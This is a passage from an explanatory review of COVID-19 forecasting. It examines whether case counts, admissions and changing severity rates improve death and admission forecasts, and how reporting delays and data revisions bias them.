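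The order in which cases and admissions rose also changed over time, and a model with fixed coefficients cannot capture such changes. In Massachusetts, admissions began to rise after cases in spring 2021 but before them in summer 2022. In California, admissions rose before cases in October 2021 and several weeks after them in spring 2022.

The table shows the average WIS of the selected models and the share of test-period outcomes that fell inside their 95% intervals.

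| State and inputs | WIS, validation | WIS, test | Coverage, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, admissions only | 124.8 | 130.0 | 94% |
| California, with report-date cases (Johns Hopkins) | 114.1 | 130.2 | 92% |
| California, with report-date cases (state) | 115.4 | 139.3 | 92% |
| California, with test-date cases | 104.8 | 141.3 | 89% |
| Massachusetts, admissions only | 19.6 | 26.4 | 91% |
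| Massachusetts, with report-date cases | 18.6 | 24.1 | 94% |
| Massachusetts, with test-date cases | 17.2 | 29.2 | 93% |

Test-date cases improved forecasts in the validation period but worsened them in the test period. In the validation period, they reduced the WIS by 16% in California and 12% in Massachusetts, and the best model in each state used them. In the test period, the models with test-date cases ranked last in both states, with a WIS 9% and 11% higher than the admissions-only models. The 95% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes in the validation period but only 89% to 94% in the test period.

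Adding report-date cases reduced the WIS by 9% in Massachusetts but made almost no difference in California when the cases came from Johns Hopkins. The 9% reduction is weak evidence that cases help. The two Californian report-date series were almost identical once smoothed, yet their test scores differed by 7%, largely because of forecasts made in a single week of January 2022. A year of weekly forecasts contains only a few waves, so one bad week can change which model scores best.

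The models scored about equally well up to two weeks ahead, but beyond three weeks the test-date models were clearly worse. In Massachusetts, most of the difference came from two forecasts near the Omicron peak, when the test-date model's errors were enormous. It had beaten the others in the other 13 of the 15 weeks around that winter. Those two forecasts may not fully explain the results, though, because Reich and colleagues mention that their results also held for median scores, which two bad weeks would hardly affect.

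### Why cases helped in one wave and hurt in another

Reich and colleagues examined one forecast from each state. The table gives each model's forecast of admissions on a single day four weeks ahead, with 80% intervals in brackets. The report-date figures for California use the Johns Hopkins series.

| Inputs | California, 9 August 2021 | Massachusetts, 31 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 458 (174–989) | 441 (258–703) |
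| With report-date cases | 319 (156–633) | 433 (268–691) |
| With test-date cases | 699 (358–1,313) | 1,559 (1,032–2,423) |
| Observed | 976 | 198 |

The California forecasts date from 12 July 2021, when the Delta wave was just beginning. The test-date model captured the rise in cases and forecast about 11,300 a day by 9 August, not far below the actual average of 12,840. The report-date model forecast only about 3,600. Both models' case forecasts influenced their admissions forecasts. As a result, the test-date model's admissions forecast was 28% too low, compared with 53% for the admissions-only model, and the report-date model did worse than both.

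The Massachusetts forecasts date from 3 January 2022, shortly before the Omicron peak. Test-date cases had quadrupled in three weeks to about 18,000 a day, growing 59% a week. The test-date model forecast 83,500 cases a day by 31 January, or growth of 47% a week for another four weeks. Cases peaked on 8 January at about 23,200 a day and had fallen to about 4,700 by the end of the month. The test-date model's forecast of admissions was too high by a factor of almost eight, and the other two models' forecasts were too high by a factor of a little over two.

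On both dates, the test-date model extrapolated most of the recent growth in cases. This worked in July 2021, when the wave kept growing for at least four more weeks, but failed in January 2022, when the wave peaked five days later. Apart from a slight flattening in the latest counts, the January data gave little sign that the peak was so close. Cases led admissions by only three or four days, so nearly all of a four-week forecast of admissions depended on the forecast of cases. Using a case series that responded faster to growth made the extrapolation steeper.

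The January forecast was more than three times the eventual peak of 495 admissions a day, and Reich and colleagues warn that hospitals might have made costly and unnecessary preparations. In July, however, a hospital that relied on past admissions alone would have prepared for fewer than half of the patients who came.

Reich and colleagues conclude that case counts are not an "easy win" for forecasting admissions, and they expect this to hold for many other models. The experiment gives weaker support to that expectation than to the conclusion, because it covered two states and one family of linear models, each fitted to all the data since October 2020. They acknowledge that case counts might sometimes help more in models that are fitted to recent data or have coefficients that change over time.

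The English hospital study by Meakin and colleagues provides some evidence that cases can add something. It used only the last six weeks of data, and cases helped when the case forecasts were good. *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (2023) reports that leading indicators can improve forecasts of English admissions, particularly when the epidemic changes direction. That study covered several Omicron waves. England ended universal community testing in 2022, so forecasters had to rely more on sources other than confirmed cases. The result therefore supports using early signals in general more than using case counts.

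### Tests on deaths

Cases should improve forecasts of deaths more than forecasts of admissions, because deaths lag further behind cases. Few studies isolate the effect of added predictors on death forecasts, since most published comparisons change something else at the same time. A search for tests published between 2024 and 2026 that compared death forecasts with and without the added predictors found none. One reason may be that national US reporting of case and death totals ended in 2023.

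One of the earliest comparisons covered US counties. Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, forecast each county's cumulative deaths up to two weeks ahead. One of their models used the same formula for every county and only past deaths. With $D_t$ for cumulative deaths up to day $t$, it was

$$\hat D_{t+1} = \exp\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(D_t + 1)\big)$$

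An expanded version added the logarithms of the county's cumulative cases and of the cumulative cases and deaths in neighbouring counties. To forecast $k$ days ahead, it used these extra series with a lag of $k$ days, so it did not require a forecast of cases. A third model was fitted to each county separately, as a straight line through that county's deaths over the last four days.

For each day, Altieri and colleagues averaged the percentage errors over all counties with at least ten deaths. The table gives the median of these daily averages from 22 March to 20 June 2020.

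| Days ahead | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formula, deaths only | 12.6% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| Shared formula with cases and neighbouring counties | 9.6% | 18.5% | 31.2% |
| Straight line, deaths only | 9.4% | 18.6% | 33.2% |
| Straight line combined with expanded formula | 8.2% | 15.1% | 26.5% |

Adding the extra series halved the shared formula's error at 14 days. The expanded formula used deaths in neighbouring counties as well as cases, so the comparison cannot show how much cases contributed. The straight line did almost as well without any extra series. Much of the gain may therefore have come from correcting the original formula's poor assumption that deaths would grow in the same way in every county with the same total.

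The expanded formula also looks worse on other measures. Its median error at seven days was 23 deaths per county, against 12 for the straight line. At 14 days, its average percentage error exceeded 1,000% on the worst tenth of days, compared with 225% for the original shared formula and 87% for the straight line.

The combined forecast gives better evidence for the extra series. Altieri and colleagues averaged the straight line and the expanded formula, giving more weight in each county to whichever had recently done better. The combined forecast's median percentage error was about a fifth lower than the straight line's at both 7 and 14 days. But averaging two different forecasts often reduces error even if neither uses better data. Isolating the value of the extra series would also require combining the straight line with the deaths-only formula, which they did not report. They had also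 tuned their methods on data up to 10 May, so only the last six weeks of the evaluation used new data.

*Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) comes closer to testing whether hospital data help forecast deaths. It started from a standard epidemic model that divides each US state's population into susceptible, exposed, infected and removed people. A fuller version added groups, including patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators, and used data on those patients to fit the model. The table shows the average error in 14-day forecasts of state deaths, starting from three dates in 2020.

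| Model | 25 May | 1 June | 8 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard groups | 50.0 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| With extra groups and hospital data | 32.9 | 23.8 | 26.5 |

The fuller model's error was about a third lower each time. Both versions also used other information about each state to set the rates at which people moved between groups. Without that information, adding the extra groups and hospital data reduced the error by 21%, 52% and 60%. These gains are large, but the model's structure changed along with the data, so the hospital data may account for only part of them. The three forecast periods also overlap and all fall in the decline after the first US wave, and the models used data revised after the forecast dates.

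### The German and Polish comparison

The strongest evidence that cases help forecast deaths comes from Bosse and colleagues' forecasts for Germany and Poland. Their convolution of cases beat their deaths-only model by about a third two weeks ahead. They conclude that a model that ignores past cases uses the available information inefficiently.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two models also differed in how they worked. The deaths-only model in effect continued the latest exponential trend in deaths. The same method also did badly on cases, even though it had the right series to work with. Its WIS was 1.40 times that of the ensemble of other teams' models for cases and 1.79 times for deaths. So some of its error on deaths probably came from the way it extrapolated, and a more cautious deaths-only model would have been a stronger baseline.

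Bosse and colleagues also tested what their models added to the ensemble. Including the convolution model would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every horizon, especially longer ones, even though the convolution model alone was less accurate than the ensemble. Adding the deaths-only model mostly made the ensemble worse, which suggests that the convolution model contributed information the other models lacked. However, the convolution model helped when they combined forecasts by taking the median of the models' quantiles, but usually made the ensemble slightly worse when they took the mean. The comparison also covered only two countries and one winter.

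### Forecasters who left cases out

Krymova, Béjar and colleagues (2021), in *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide*, made daily forecasts for nearly 200 countries. One of their first approaches was to forecast deaths from lagged cases. They note that this worked well in the United States, but they gave it up because it failed in a number of other places. In Egypt in November and December 2021, for example, deaths rose and then fell while reported cases hardly changed. The possible reasons they give for such failures include changes in testing and reporting, new variants, and the virus moving between more and less vulnerable groups.

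Instead, they removed the weekly cycle and outliers from past deaths and extended the latest trend. They used a straight line when deaths were rising, to avoid forecasting explosive growth, and an exponential curve when deaths were falling, so forecasts could not drop below zero. Their one-week-ahead forecasts for 31 European countries were about as accurate as those of two other models that regularly submitted forecasts to the European hub.

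This shows that past deaths can be enough for a competitive forecast one week ahead, which is also the horizon at which they are most informative. Krymova and colleagues did not publish scores for the approach they abandoned, so their results don't show whether including cases would have made the forecasts worse. Leaving out cases was sensible for a single method that must run in nearly 200 countries, but a forecaster working on one country with steady testing has less reason to leave them out.

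Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, similarly relied mainly on deaths for 81 countries between March and November 2020, because testing varied so much between countries and over time. One of their three models used cases, in a convolution with the latest estimate of the severity rate. But their main results cover only the average of the three models, so readers cannot tell from them whether the model with cases did better.

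The averaged model beat a no-change forecast one week ahead in 74% of weeks when deaths were clearly rising and 77% of weeks when they were clearly falling. When the trend was uncertain, the no-change forecast did better in 75% of weeks. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that, because they relied on deaths, their estimates described the spread of infection about 19 days earlier.

*Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023) includes past admissions in its national model of deaths, along with past deaths and Google searches. The comparison reported for that model tests the value of adding data on flu-like illness. Both versions included admissions, so the comparison doesn't show how much admissions contributed.

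### When the extra series should matter most

The argument for using cases and admissions is strongest when the epidemic changes direction. In the earlier worked example, weekly cases rise from 10,000 to 20,000 in week 5 and 40,000 in week 6, then fall back to 20,000 in week 7. By the end of week 6, weekly deaths have risen only from 100 to 120. A no-change forecast gives 120 deaths for each of the next two weeks. A convolution that assumes cases will stay at 40,000 gives 200 and 310. The actual numbers are 200 and 270.

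The convolution also predicts the fall in deaths. At the end of week 8, deaths have reached 270, but cases are already back to 10,000. If the forecaster assumes cases will stay there, the convolution correctly gives 240 and 160 deaths for the next two weeks, while the no-change forecast gives 270 for both. Before the surge, when cases and deaths are both steady, the two methods give the same forecast. A test on mostly quiet weeks would therefore show little benefit from cases, even if they were very useful in the weeks that mattered most.

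This example favors the convolution because the forecaster knows the delays and the severity rate exactly. If the severity rate fell from 1% to 0.5% for cases from week 5 onwards, there would be 100 deaths in week 6 and 120 in week 7. A forecaster who still used 1% would predict 200 deaths for week 7, an error of 80, while the no-change forecast of 100 would be off by 20.

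## What happens when the share of cases that end in death changes?

If the share of cases that end in death halves and a forecaster keeps using the old figure, death forecasts based on case counts will soon be twice as high as actual deaths, even if the case counts and the assumed delays from case to death are accurate. Changes at least that large happened within months during the COVID-19 pandemic.

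### Why the severity rate changes

Testing can change the case-fatality rate even if the disease stays the same. Suppose 100,000 people catch the virus in a week and 500 of them will die. If tests find 50,000 of the infections, including all the fatal ones, the case-fatality rate is 1%. If the government cuts testing and tests find only 25,000 of the infections, still including all the fatal ones, the rate rises to 2%. A forecaster who still used 1% would predict 250 deaths instead of 500.

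More testing lowers the share of cases that end in death because it adds mild cases to the count. In the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, about 8% of people with a confirmed infection died in the first year of the pandemic, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% in January and February 2022, according to *Short-term acute outcomes by clinical and socioeconomic characteristics in adults with SARS-CoV-2*. The region recorded 181,122 cases in the first year and 410,600 in those two months. Wider testing probably explains part of the fall, along with vaccines and a new variant.

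The rate also depends on who catches the virus. Before vaccines, the share of infected people who died ranged from below 0.01% for children to roughly 15% for people over 85, according to *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*. Suppose 8% of cases aged 70 or over die and 0.2% of younger cases do. If older people make up 10% of cases, the overall rate is 0.98%. If they make up 5%, it is 0.59%, although the risk in each age group is the same.

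Vaccines, past infection and better treatment all lower the risk of death. Slides from the White House's *COVID Press Briefing* (2022) of 2 February give 9.7 weekly deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people, 0.7 per 100,000 people with a primary course of vaccine and 0.1 per 100,000 people with a booster. These figures overstate how much vaccination lowers the share of cases that end in death, because vaccinated people were also less likely to catch the virus.

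New variants can be more or less deadly than the ones they replace. *Changes in the intrinsic severity of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2* reports that the case-fatality rate among unvaccinated people in South Korea was 2.49% in the Delta period and 0.63% in the Omicron period. A UK study cited in *Severity of the Omicron SARS‐CoV‐2 variant compared with the previous lineages* found a 67% lower risk of death with Omicron than with Delta after adjusting for age, vaccination and other factors.

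Omicron may look especially mild because Delta was unusually severe. Harvard Magazine's *Does Omicron Cause “Mild” COVID-19?* quotes the researchers Bhattacharyya and Hanage, who argue that Omicron was about as severe as Alpha and the original strain in people without immunity. If Omicron killed fewer people mainly because so many were already immune, a severity rate borrowed from a highly vaccinated country would be too low for forecasting deaths in a country where few people had been vaccinated or infected.

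### What a model fitted before Omicron would have forecast

*Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization During the Early Omicron* (Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues, 2022) compares three US waves: winter 2020–21, Delta, and the first four weeks of Omicron, ending 15 January 2022. It reports deaths per case at each peak, using case counts from three weeks earlier, and the share of COVID-19 patients in 199 hospitals who died. The worldwide estimates in the table come from an earlier study cited in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

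| Deaths as a share of | Before Delta | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, worldwide | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Cases, United States | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| COVID-19 patients, 199 US hospitals | 12.9% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

*Tracking temporal variations of fatality and symptomology correlated with COVID-19 dominant variants* cites a comparison of 50 countries in which the case-fatality rate fell from Delta to Omicron in 47. The size of the fall varied between countries.

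Suppose a forecaster in mid-January 2022 had used the US ratio from the Delta wave, 13 deaths per 1,000 cases. Reported cases averaged 798,976 a day in the week to 15 January, so the forecast for three weeks later would have been about 10,400 deaths a day. Deaths actually averaged 2,459 a day in the week to 2 February and 2,313 in the week after, according to the CDC's *Interpretive Summary for February 11, 2022* (2022). The forecast would have been more than four times the actual number. Using a single lag after a sharp peak in cases explains some of the error, but not most of it.

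Even the newest ratio, the early Omicron figure of nine deaths per 1,000 cases, would have given a forecast of about 7,200 deaths a day, still roughly three times too high. Some of the deaths in that figure were probably among people infected with Delta, which was still circulating in December. Cases were also growing so fast that people who died within two weeks of a positive test came from a much larger group than the cases of three weeks earlier.

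Forecasters at the time did much better than the Delta ratio, which would have given about 73,000 deaths for the week ending 5 February. The White House's *COVID Press Briefing* (2022) of 26 January gave a range of 9,800 to 35,700 deaths for the week ending 12 February, and the average for the week to 9 February implies about 16,200. But the published range was wide, with an upper end more than three times its lower end.

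### Why recalculating the ratio gives biased answers

An obvious remedy is to recalculate the severity rate every week from the latest counts. The most common way is to divide deaths by the cases of some fixed time earlier, which gives the lagged ratio. A more careful forecaster uses the whole delay distribution and divides deaths by a weighted sum of past cases, which gives the convolutional ratio:

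$$\text{lagged ratio} = \frac{d_t}{c_{t-\ell}}, \qquad \text{convolutional ratio} = \frac{d_t}{\sum_k c_{t-k}\,\pi_k}$$

The R package *cfr* can calculate the convolutional ratio day by day. Its guide, *Estimating how disease severity varies over the course of an outbreak*, warns that the package's intervals are likely to be too narrow because the calculation assumes the delay distribution is known exactly.

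As the earlier example of a surge showed, the lagged ratio can be wrong even when severity never changes. Take the same severity rate of 1% and delay probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the forecaster divides deaths by cases two weeks earlier. If cases double every week, the ratio is

$$1\% \times (0.2\times 2 + 0.4\times 1 + 0.3\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.25) = 0.975\%$$

If cases halve every week, the ratio of deaths to cases is 1.5%. A forecaster who learned this ratio during the decline and kept using it during the next rise would predict 54% too many deaths.

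Dividing deaths by cases in the same week is much worse when cases are rising. If cases double every week, that ratio is only 0.24%. Harvard Magazine warned that Omicron's rapid spread was distorting its apparent severity because infections accumulate long before the deaths they cause.

The error also changes during a single wave. In the surge, the lagged ratio falls from 1.2% when cases peak to 0.68% two weeks later, then rises to 1.6% two weeks after that. Jeremy Goldwasser's thesis, *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, describes the same pattern in an analysis of this bias that he and four colleagues first released in 2024. Its rule of thumb is that the lagged ratio tends to be too high when cases rise quickly, to drop when they fall quickly, and to jump when they level out after a fall.

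The convolutional ratio avoids these swings if the delay distribution is right, but it reacts slowly when severity changes. Suppose the severity rate drops from 1% to 0.5% for all cases from a certain week onwards. Most people who die over the next two weeks tested positive before the drop. The table shows the convolutional ratio after the drop, while the true rate stays at 0.5%.

| Weeks after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
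|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases double every week | 0.79% | 0.59% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Cases are steady | 0.90% | 0.70% | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| Cases halve every week | 0.97% | 0.83% | 0.63% | 0.50% |

*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* gives the general formula for this error. With $p_t$ for the severity rate among cases in week $t$, the expected error is

$$\sum_k w_{t,k}\,(p_{t-k} - p_t), \qquad w_{t,k} = \frac{c_{t-k}\,\pi_k}{\sum_j c_{t-j}\,\pi_j}$$

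The error is a weighted average of the differences between past severity rates and the current one. It is zero if severity has been constant, positive if severity has been falling and negative if it has been rising. The error is larger when cases are falling because older cases then have more weight.

The resulting forecast error grows with the horizon. If cases hold steady at 10,000 a week, a forecaster who calculates a ratio of 0.9% one week after the change will predict 90 deaths for each of the next three weeks. Actual deaths will be 70, 55 and 50, so the forecast is 29% too high one week ahead and 80% too high three weeks ahead.

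Using a single lag can add to the error. If cases are halving every week, the lagged ratio in the week after the change is 1.45%, almost three times the true rate.

### The bias in US hospital data

Goldwasser and his colleagues tested both ratios on US data from November 2020 to December 2022, using hospital admissions instead of cases. For comparison, they took death rates from a national survey of 601 hospitals and adjusted them for deaths outside hospital.

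When the Delta wave began in summer 2021, both ratios were slow to reflect the rise in the share of patients who died. In spring 2022, they wrongly indicated another rise. The survey-based estimate of this share stayed around 15% until April, then fell to 9% over the next two months. Both ratios rose sharply as the estimate neared 9%, and the lagged ratio came close to 30%. Admissions had fallen from more than 20,000 a day in mid-January to about 1,500 by 1 April, so people admitted during the winter wave still accounted for many of the deaths.

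The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it covers only a small share of US hospitals, but simulations with a known severity rate support the same conclusion. With a constant death rate of 10% among patients, the lagged ratio reached 13% when the mean delay was 12 days and 15% when it was 24 days. The convolutional ratio stayed at 10%, but its advantage was that it used the exact delay distribution.

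### Estimating all the severity rates together

The 2025 method estimates the severity rate for every day in one calculation. It is called deconvolution because it reverses the convolution, using known cases or admissions, deaths and delays to find the severity rates that best explain the deaths.

The method assumes that a person who enters the case count on day $t-k$ dies on day $t$ with probability $p_{t-k}\,\pi_k$, independently of everyone else. The number of deaths on a given day is then a sum of yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities, which has a Poisson-binomial distribution. Exact calculations with this distribution are impractical for large counts, so Goldwasser and colleagues approximate it with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean, $\mu_t$, the number of deaths the convolution predicts. In their national example, the Poisson variance was only 1.28% larger than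 the exact one.

There are more severity rates to estimate than daily death counts, so many different curves could fit the data equally well. The researchers therefore add a penalty on changes in the severity rate. The simplest version chooses the rates that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(\mu_t - d_t \log \mu_t\right) + \lambda \sum_t |p_{t+1} - p_t|$$

The first sum is small when the rates fit the deaths well. The second is a penalty that adds up the day-to-day changes in the rate, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This type of penalty makes most of the changes exactly zero, so the estimated rate stays flat for long periods and then jumps. Other versions fit sloping lines or curves between the break points. The researchers choose $\lambda$ by leaving out every fifth day of deaths and checking how well the model predicts them.

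Qu, Lee and Lam (2022), in *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time*, had already used the flat-then-jump penalty, but with squared errors instead of the Poisson model. Their estimates for the most recent days were unstable because the latest day's severity rate affects only one death count, leaving little data to estimate it. Goldwasser and colleagues add a penalty that smooths the most recent weeks more heavily.

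The worked example shows why recent severity rates are hard to estimate. When the rate halves from 1% to 0.5% and cases stay steady, weekly deaths fall from 100 to 90, 70, 55 and then 50. That single drop in the rate explains all the counts exactly, so deconvolution can find it once they are all available. But one week after the change, the only new evidence is a count of 90 instead of the expected 100. The Poisson model gives that count a standard deviation of 10, so the difference could easily be chance. The next week's count of 70 is much less likely to be chance.

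### How well deconvolution works

To measure accuracy against a known severity rate, Goldwasser and colleagues simulated deaths from actual COVID-19 admissions for the United States and each of the 50 states. They gave each of the four main variants its own death rate and mixed the rates according to how common each variant was. They then tried to recover the rates from the simulated data. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The deconvolution figures are for the flat-then-jump version.

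| Method | With hindsight | In real time |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged ratio | 1.66 | 2.70 |
| Convolutional ratio | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 1.85 |

With hindsight, deconvolution reduced the error by an average of about 15% across regions compared with the convolutional ratio and 55% compared with the lagged ratio. In real time, the reductions were 11% to 17% and 24% to 29%, depending on the version. Forecasters can only use the real-time estimates, which had nearly three times the error of the estimates made with hindsight. The real-time test was also harder because its simulated deaths were noisier and had longer delays, to imitate counts by date of report.

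These tests favoured deconvolution in some ways. The simulated deaths broadly followed the model's assumptions, and both deconvolution and the convolutional ratio used the true delay distribution. The researchers also tried assumed mean delays that were wrong by up to three days for retrospective estimates and up to five days for real-time ones. All the methods became less accurate, but deconvolution still did better.

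In Pennsylvania, estimates made with hindsight put the share of patients who died at around 30% in early 2021, 20% in the first Omicron wave and 10% afterwards. The real-time ratios jumped to about 40% at the early 2021 peak, while the real-time deconvolution estimate stayed near 30%. In April 2022 the ratios rose as the Omicron wave passed, but the deconvolution estimate held steady and then declined. Nobody knows the true rates, and a smoother estimate is not necessarily more accurate, but here the real-time deconvolution estimates were closer to the estimates that all the methods gave with hindsight.

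Deconvolution still requires a good estimate of the delay distribution, and the method does not yet provide confidence intervals. Goldwasser and colleagues scored the severity estimates but not forecasts of deaths made with them. A better estimate of current severity should improve those forecasts, but they did not measure by how much.

### Shorter windows and changing coefficients

A simpler response is to refit the model only on recent data, as Meakin and colleagues did with six-week windows for English hospitals. Old ratios can become useless. ContagionLive (2026) reports that researchers estimating the U.S. burden of COVID-19 discarded multipliers from before 2022 because severity and health care use had changed.

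Short windows make the estimates noisier. In a state with 10 deaths a week, chance gives a one-week ratio a standard error of about 32%. Averaging over four weeks halves that to 16% but slows the response. In the example with steady cases, a four-week average of the convolutional ratio is still 0.66% four weeks after severity falls to 0.5%, and reaches 0.5% only after seven weeks. In the real-time tests by Goldwasser and colleagues, the automatic tuning nearly always selected four weeks, the longest window allowed, for the two ratios. They point out that such long windows defeat much of the purpose of tracking severity in real time.

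A model with time-varying coefficients lets the severity rate drift a little each week instead of dropping old data abruptly. In a simple version, the forecaster moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest convolutional ratio:

$$\hat p_t = \hat p_{t-1} + g\left(\frac{d_t}{\sum_k c_{t-k}\,\pi_k} - \hat p_{t-1}\right)$$

With $g = 0.3$, the estimate in the same example falls from 1% to only 0.70% after four weeks. With $g = 0.8$, it falls to 0.52%, but 80% of any random error in the latest week's ratio then enters the estimate. If the model uses a single lag instead of the full delay distribution, the coefficient will also drift when cases switch from growth to decline, and the forecaster may mistake that drift for a change in severity.

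### Using admissions, age groups or variants

Forecasting deaths from admissions instead of cases removes much of the effect of changes in testing. In the US Delta wave, daily deaths peaked at 15.7% of the peak in daily admissions. Applying this ratio to the next peak in admissions, 21,586 a day in the week to 15 January 2022, gives about 3,380 deaths a day, which is 37% above the 2,459 recorded around the start of February. The same calculation with cases gives about 9,360 deaths a day, nearly four times the recorded number.

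Admissions give a shorter warning than case counts, and they don't solve the problem completely. The share of hospital patients who die also changes, as the Pennsylvania estimates show. During the Omicron wave, admissions probably also included more people who were in hospital for other reasons. And only about 60% of COVID-19 deaths in 2022 took place in hospital, according to a CDC analysis cited in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*.

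Separate series for each age group help when the age mix of cases changes. In the earlier example, where the overall rate falls from 0.98% to 0.59% because fewer cases are elderly, a model with separate rates of 8% for elderly cases and 0.2% for younger ones would need no adjustment. But age-specific series would not have prevented the Omicron error, because the death rate fell within age groups. In the 199 hospitals that Iuliano and colleagues studied, the share of patients who died fell from 5.4% to 1.7% among those aged 18 to 50 and from 16.0% to 10.0% among those over 50. Splitting the data also leaves small counts. Only 38 patients aged 18 to 50 died in those hospitals during the three Omicron weeks, so chance alone gives the estimated share for that group a standard error of about 16% of its value.

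Forecasters can also give each variant its own severity rate and average the rates, weighted by each variant's share of cases, as in the simulations. If 1.3% of Delta cases and 0.3% of Omicron cases end in death, the average rate is 0.8% when half of cases are Omicron and 0.5% when four-fifths are. The forecaster can then predict a fall in severity before it appears in the deaths. However, the forecaster must estimate the new variant's severity before many people infected with it have had time to die, and needs up-to-date figures on how common the variant is. In February 2022, the median time from taking a sample to reporting its genetic sequence in the United States was about three weeks, so the CDC had to project each variant's share for the most recent weeks.

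## What happens when the counts are revised after the forecast is made?

A forecaster has to use the counts available on the day of the forecast, but health authorities keep revising those counts for weeks. Late test results and death notices come in, staff correct errors, and sometimes the definition of a case changes. The figures as they stood on a given date are called a data vintage.

Researchers often test models on the final figures, partly because many sources keep no convenient record of earlier versions. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes COVIDcast, an archive that keeps those versions. It stores each figure with the date the events happened and the date the archive issued the figure. A researcher can therefore retrieve the figures a forecaster could have seen on a past date, such as 28 September 2020.

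### How revisions get into a forecast

The most common revision is backfill, in which late records raise the counts for days already published. Until the late records arrive, the latest counts are too low, and a rise can look like a fall.

Suppose cases are growing by 25% a week and reached 12,500 last week, but only 70% of last week's positive tests have been reported. The published series for the last four weeks is therefore 6,400, 8,000, 10,000 and 8,750. The severity rate (1%) and the delays are the same as in the earlier worked example. The table shows the deaths a convolution predicts if the forecaster expects the latest weekly change in cases to continue.

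| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With complete cases | 95 | 119 | 149 | 186 |
| With 70% of last week's cases | 88 | 88 | 80 | 70 |

The forecast is only 8% too low one week ahead, because most of those deaths come from cases in earlier weeks, whose counts are complete. Four weeks ahead it is 62% too low, because the false fall in the latest count has carried over into the forecast of cases. Dropping the incomplete week would give the right answer here, but only because growth was steady. Without that week, the model would also have to forecast one week further ahead and would miss any change in trend that began that week.

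Missing deaths cause a different error. If the cases are complete but a fifth of last week's deaths have not yet been reported, a forecaster who recalculates the severity rate from that week gets 0.8% instead of 1%. The forecast is then 20% too low at every horizon.

A backlog has the opposite effect. Suppose a laboratory reports 5,000 old positive results during a week with 10,000 new cases. The convolution adds 10, 20, 15 and 5 deaths over the next four weeks, although many of those people have already recovered or died. The jump also looks like growth, so a VAR may predict still more cases. The authority may later move the old results to the right dates, but the forecaster cannot rely on this happening soon. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a spike remained in the case counts until a major correction on 19 October 2020, which also changed the earlier figures.

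Days without reports appear as false zeros in daily series. Sweden, for example, published new figures only from Tuesday to Friday. A public holiday can also distort weekly totals by pushing reports into the following week.

A change in the definition of a hospital admission can bias forecasts for weeks. If hospitals stop counting infected patients who were admitted for other reasons, reported admissions might drop by 30% overnight while deaths stay the same. A model fitted to the old counts would then forecast too few deaths until the forecaster refitted it, and for several weeks the new fit would use data from both definitions.

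### How late publication uses up a lead

A predictor series helps only if its figures arrive early enough. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, distinguish a lead that appears in past data from an operational lead, which allows for delays and revisions. A series that runs two weeks ahead of admissions but is published a week late gives one week's warning. In the US data of 2022–23, cases led admissions by one day, so publishing cases two days later than admissions would have put the case signal a day behind.

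*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a report of 1 August 2025 that used COVID-19 data up to 27 July and influenza data up to 19 July, delays of 5 and 13 days. The report's 28-day forecasts started from those dates, so they reached only 23 days past the report date for COVID-19 and 15 days for influenza.

*EpiFlow* tested how delayed data affect a VAR that forecast COVID-19 admissions in Virginia from past admissions and the amount of virus in wastewater. During surges, wastewater mostly led admissions by one to two weeks. When the researchers withheld the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data, the forecasts got worse but still beat an ARIMA model of admissions alone. A two-week delay should remove nearly all of the lead, so some of the remaining advantage may come from the different type of model. The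 study did not include a VAR without wastewater, which would have settled the question.

Deaths by date of death can lose their lead in the same way. In retrospect, they run 13 days ahead of US deaths by date of report. But Scobie and colleagues warn that the lags they measured are lower bounds in real time, because data for the most recent weeks are incomplete.

On 1 February 2022, daily deaths in Sweden seemed to be falling because counts for the most recent weeks were incomplete, but figures from two months later showed that deaths had been rising (Bergström, Günther and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*).

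One way around the problem is to track COVID-19 deaths as a percentage of all deaths. If 300 of a week's 10,000 deaths are due to COVID-19 and half of the certificates have arrived, the count is 150 but the percentage is still 3%. This works because, as Scobie and colleagues note, certificates for COVID-19 and for other causes arrive about equally fast. It fails for data such as insurance claims, where the numerator and denominator become complete at different speeds. The percentage must also be converted back into a count to forecast the number of deaths.

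### The five-indicator study

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested whether extra data series improve forecasts, using the data as they stood when each forecast was made. They forecast cases rather than deaths. On every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, they forecast the case rate 7 to 21 days ahead in each of the 306 US hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties that share hospitals. The case rate was a seven-day average per 100,000 people.

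Their basic model used only the current case rate $y_t$ and the rates one and two weeks earlier. Each of five other models added the same three values of one indicator $x$:

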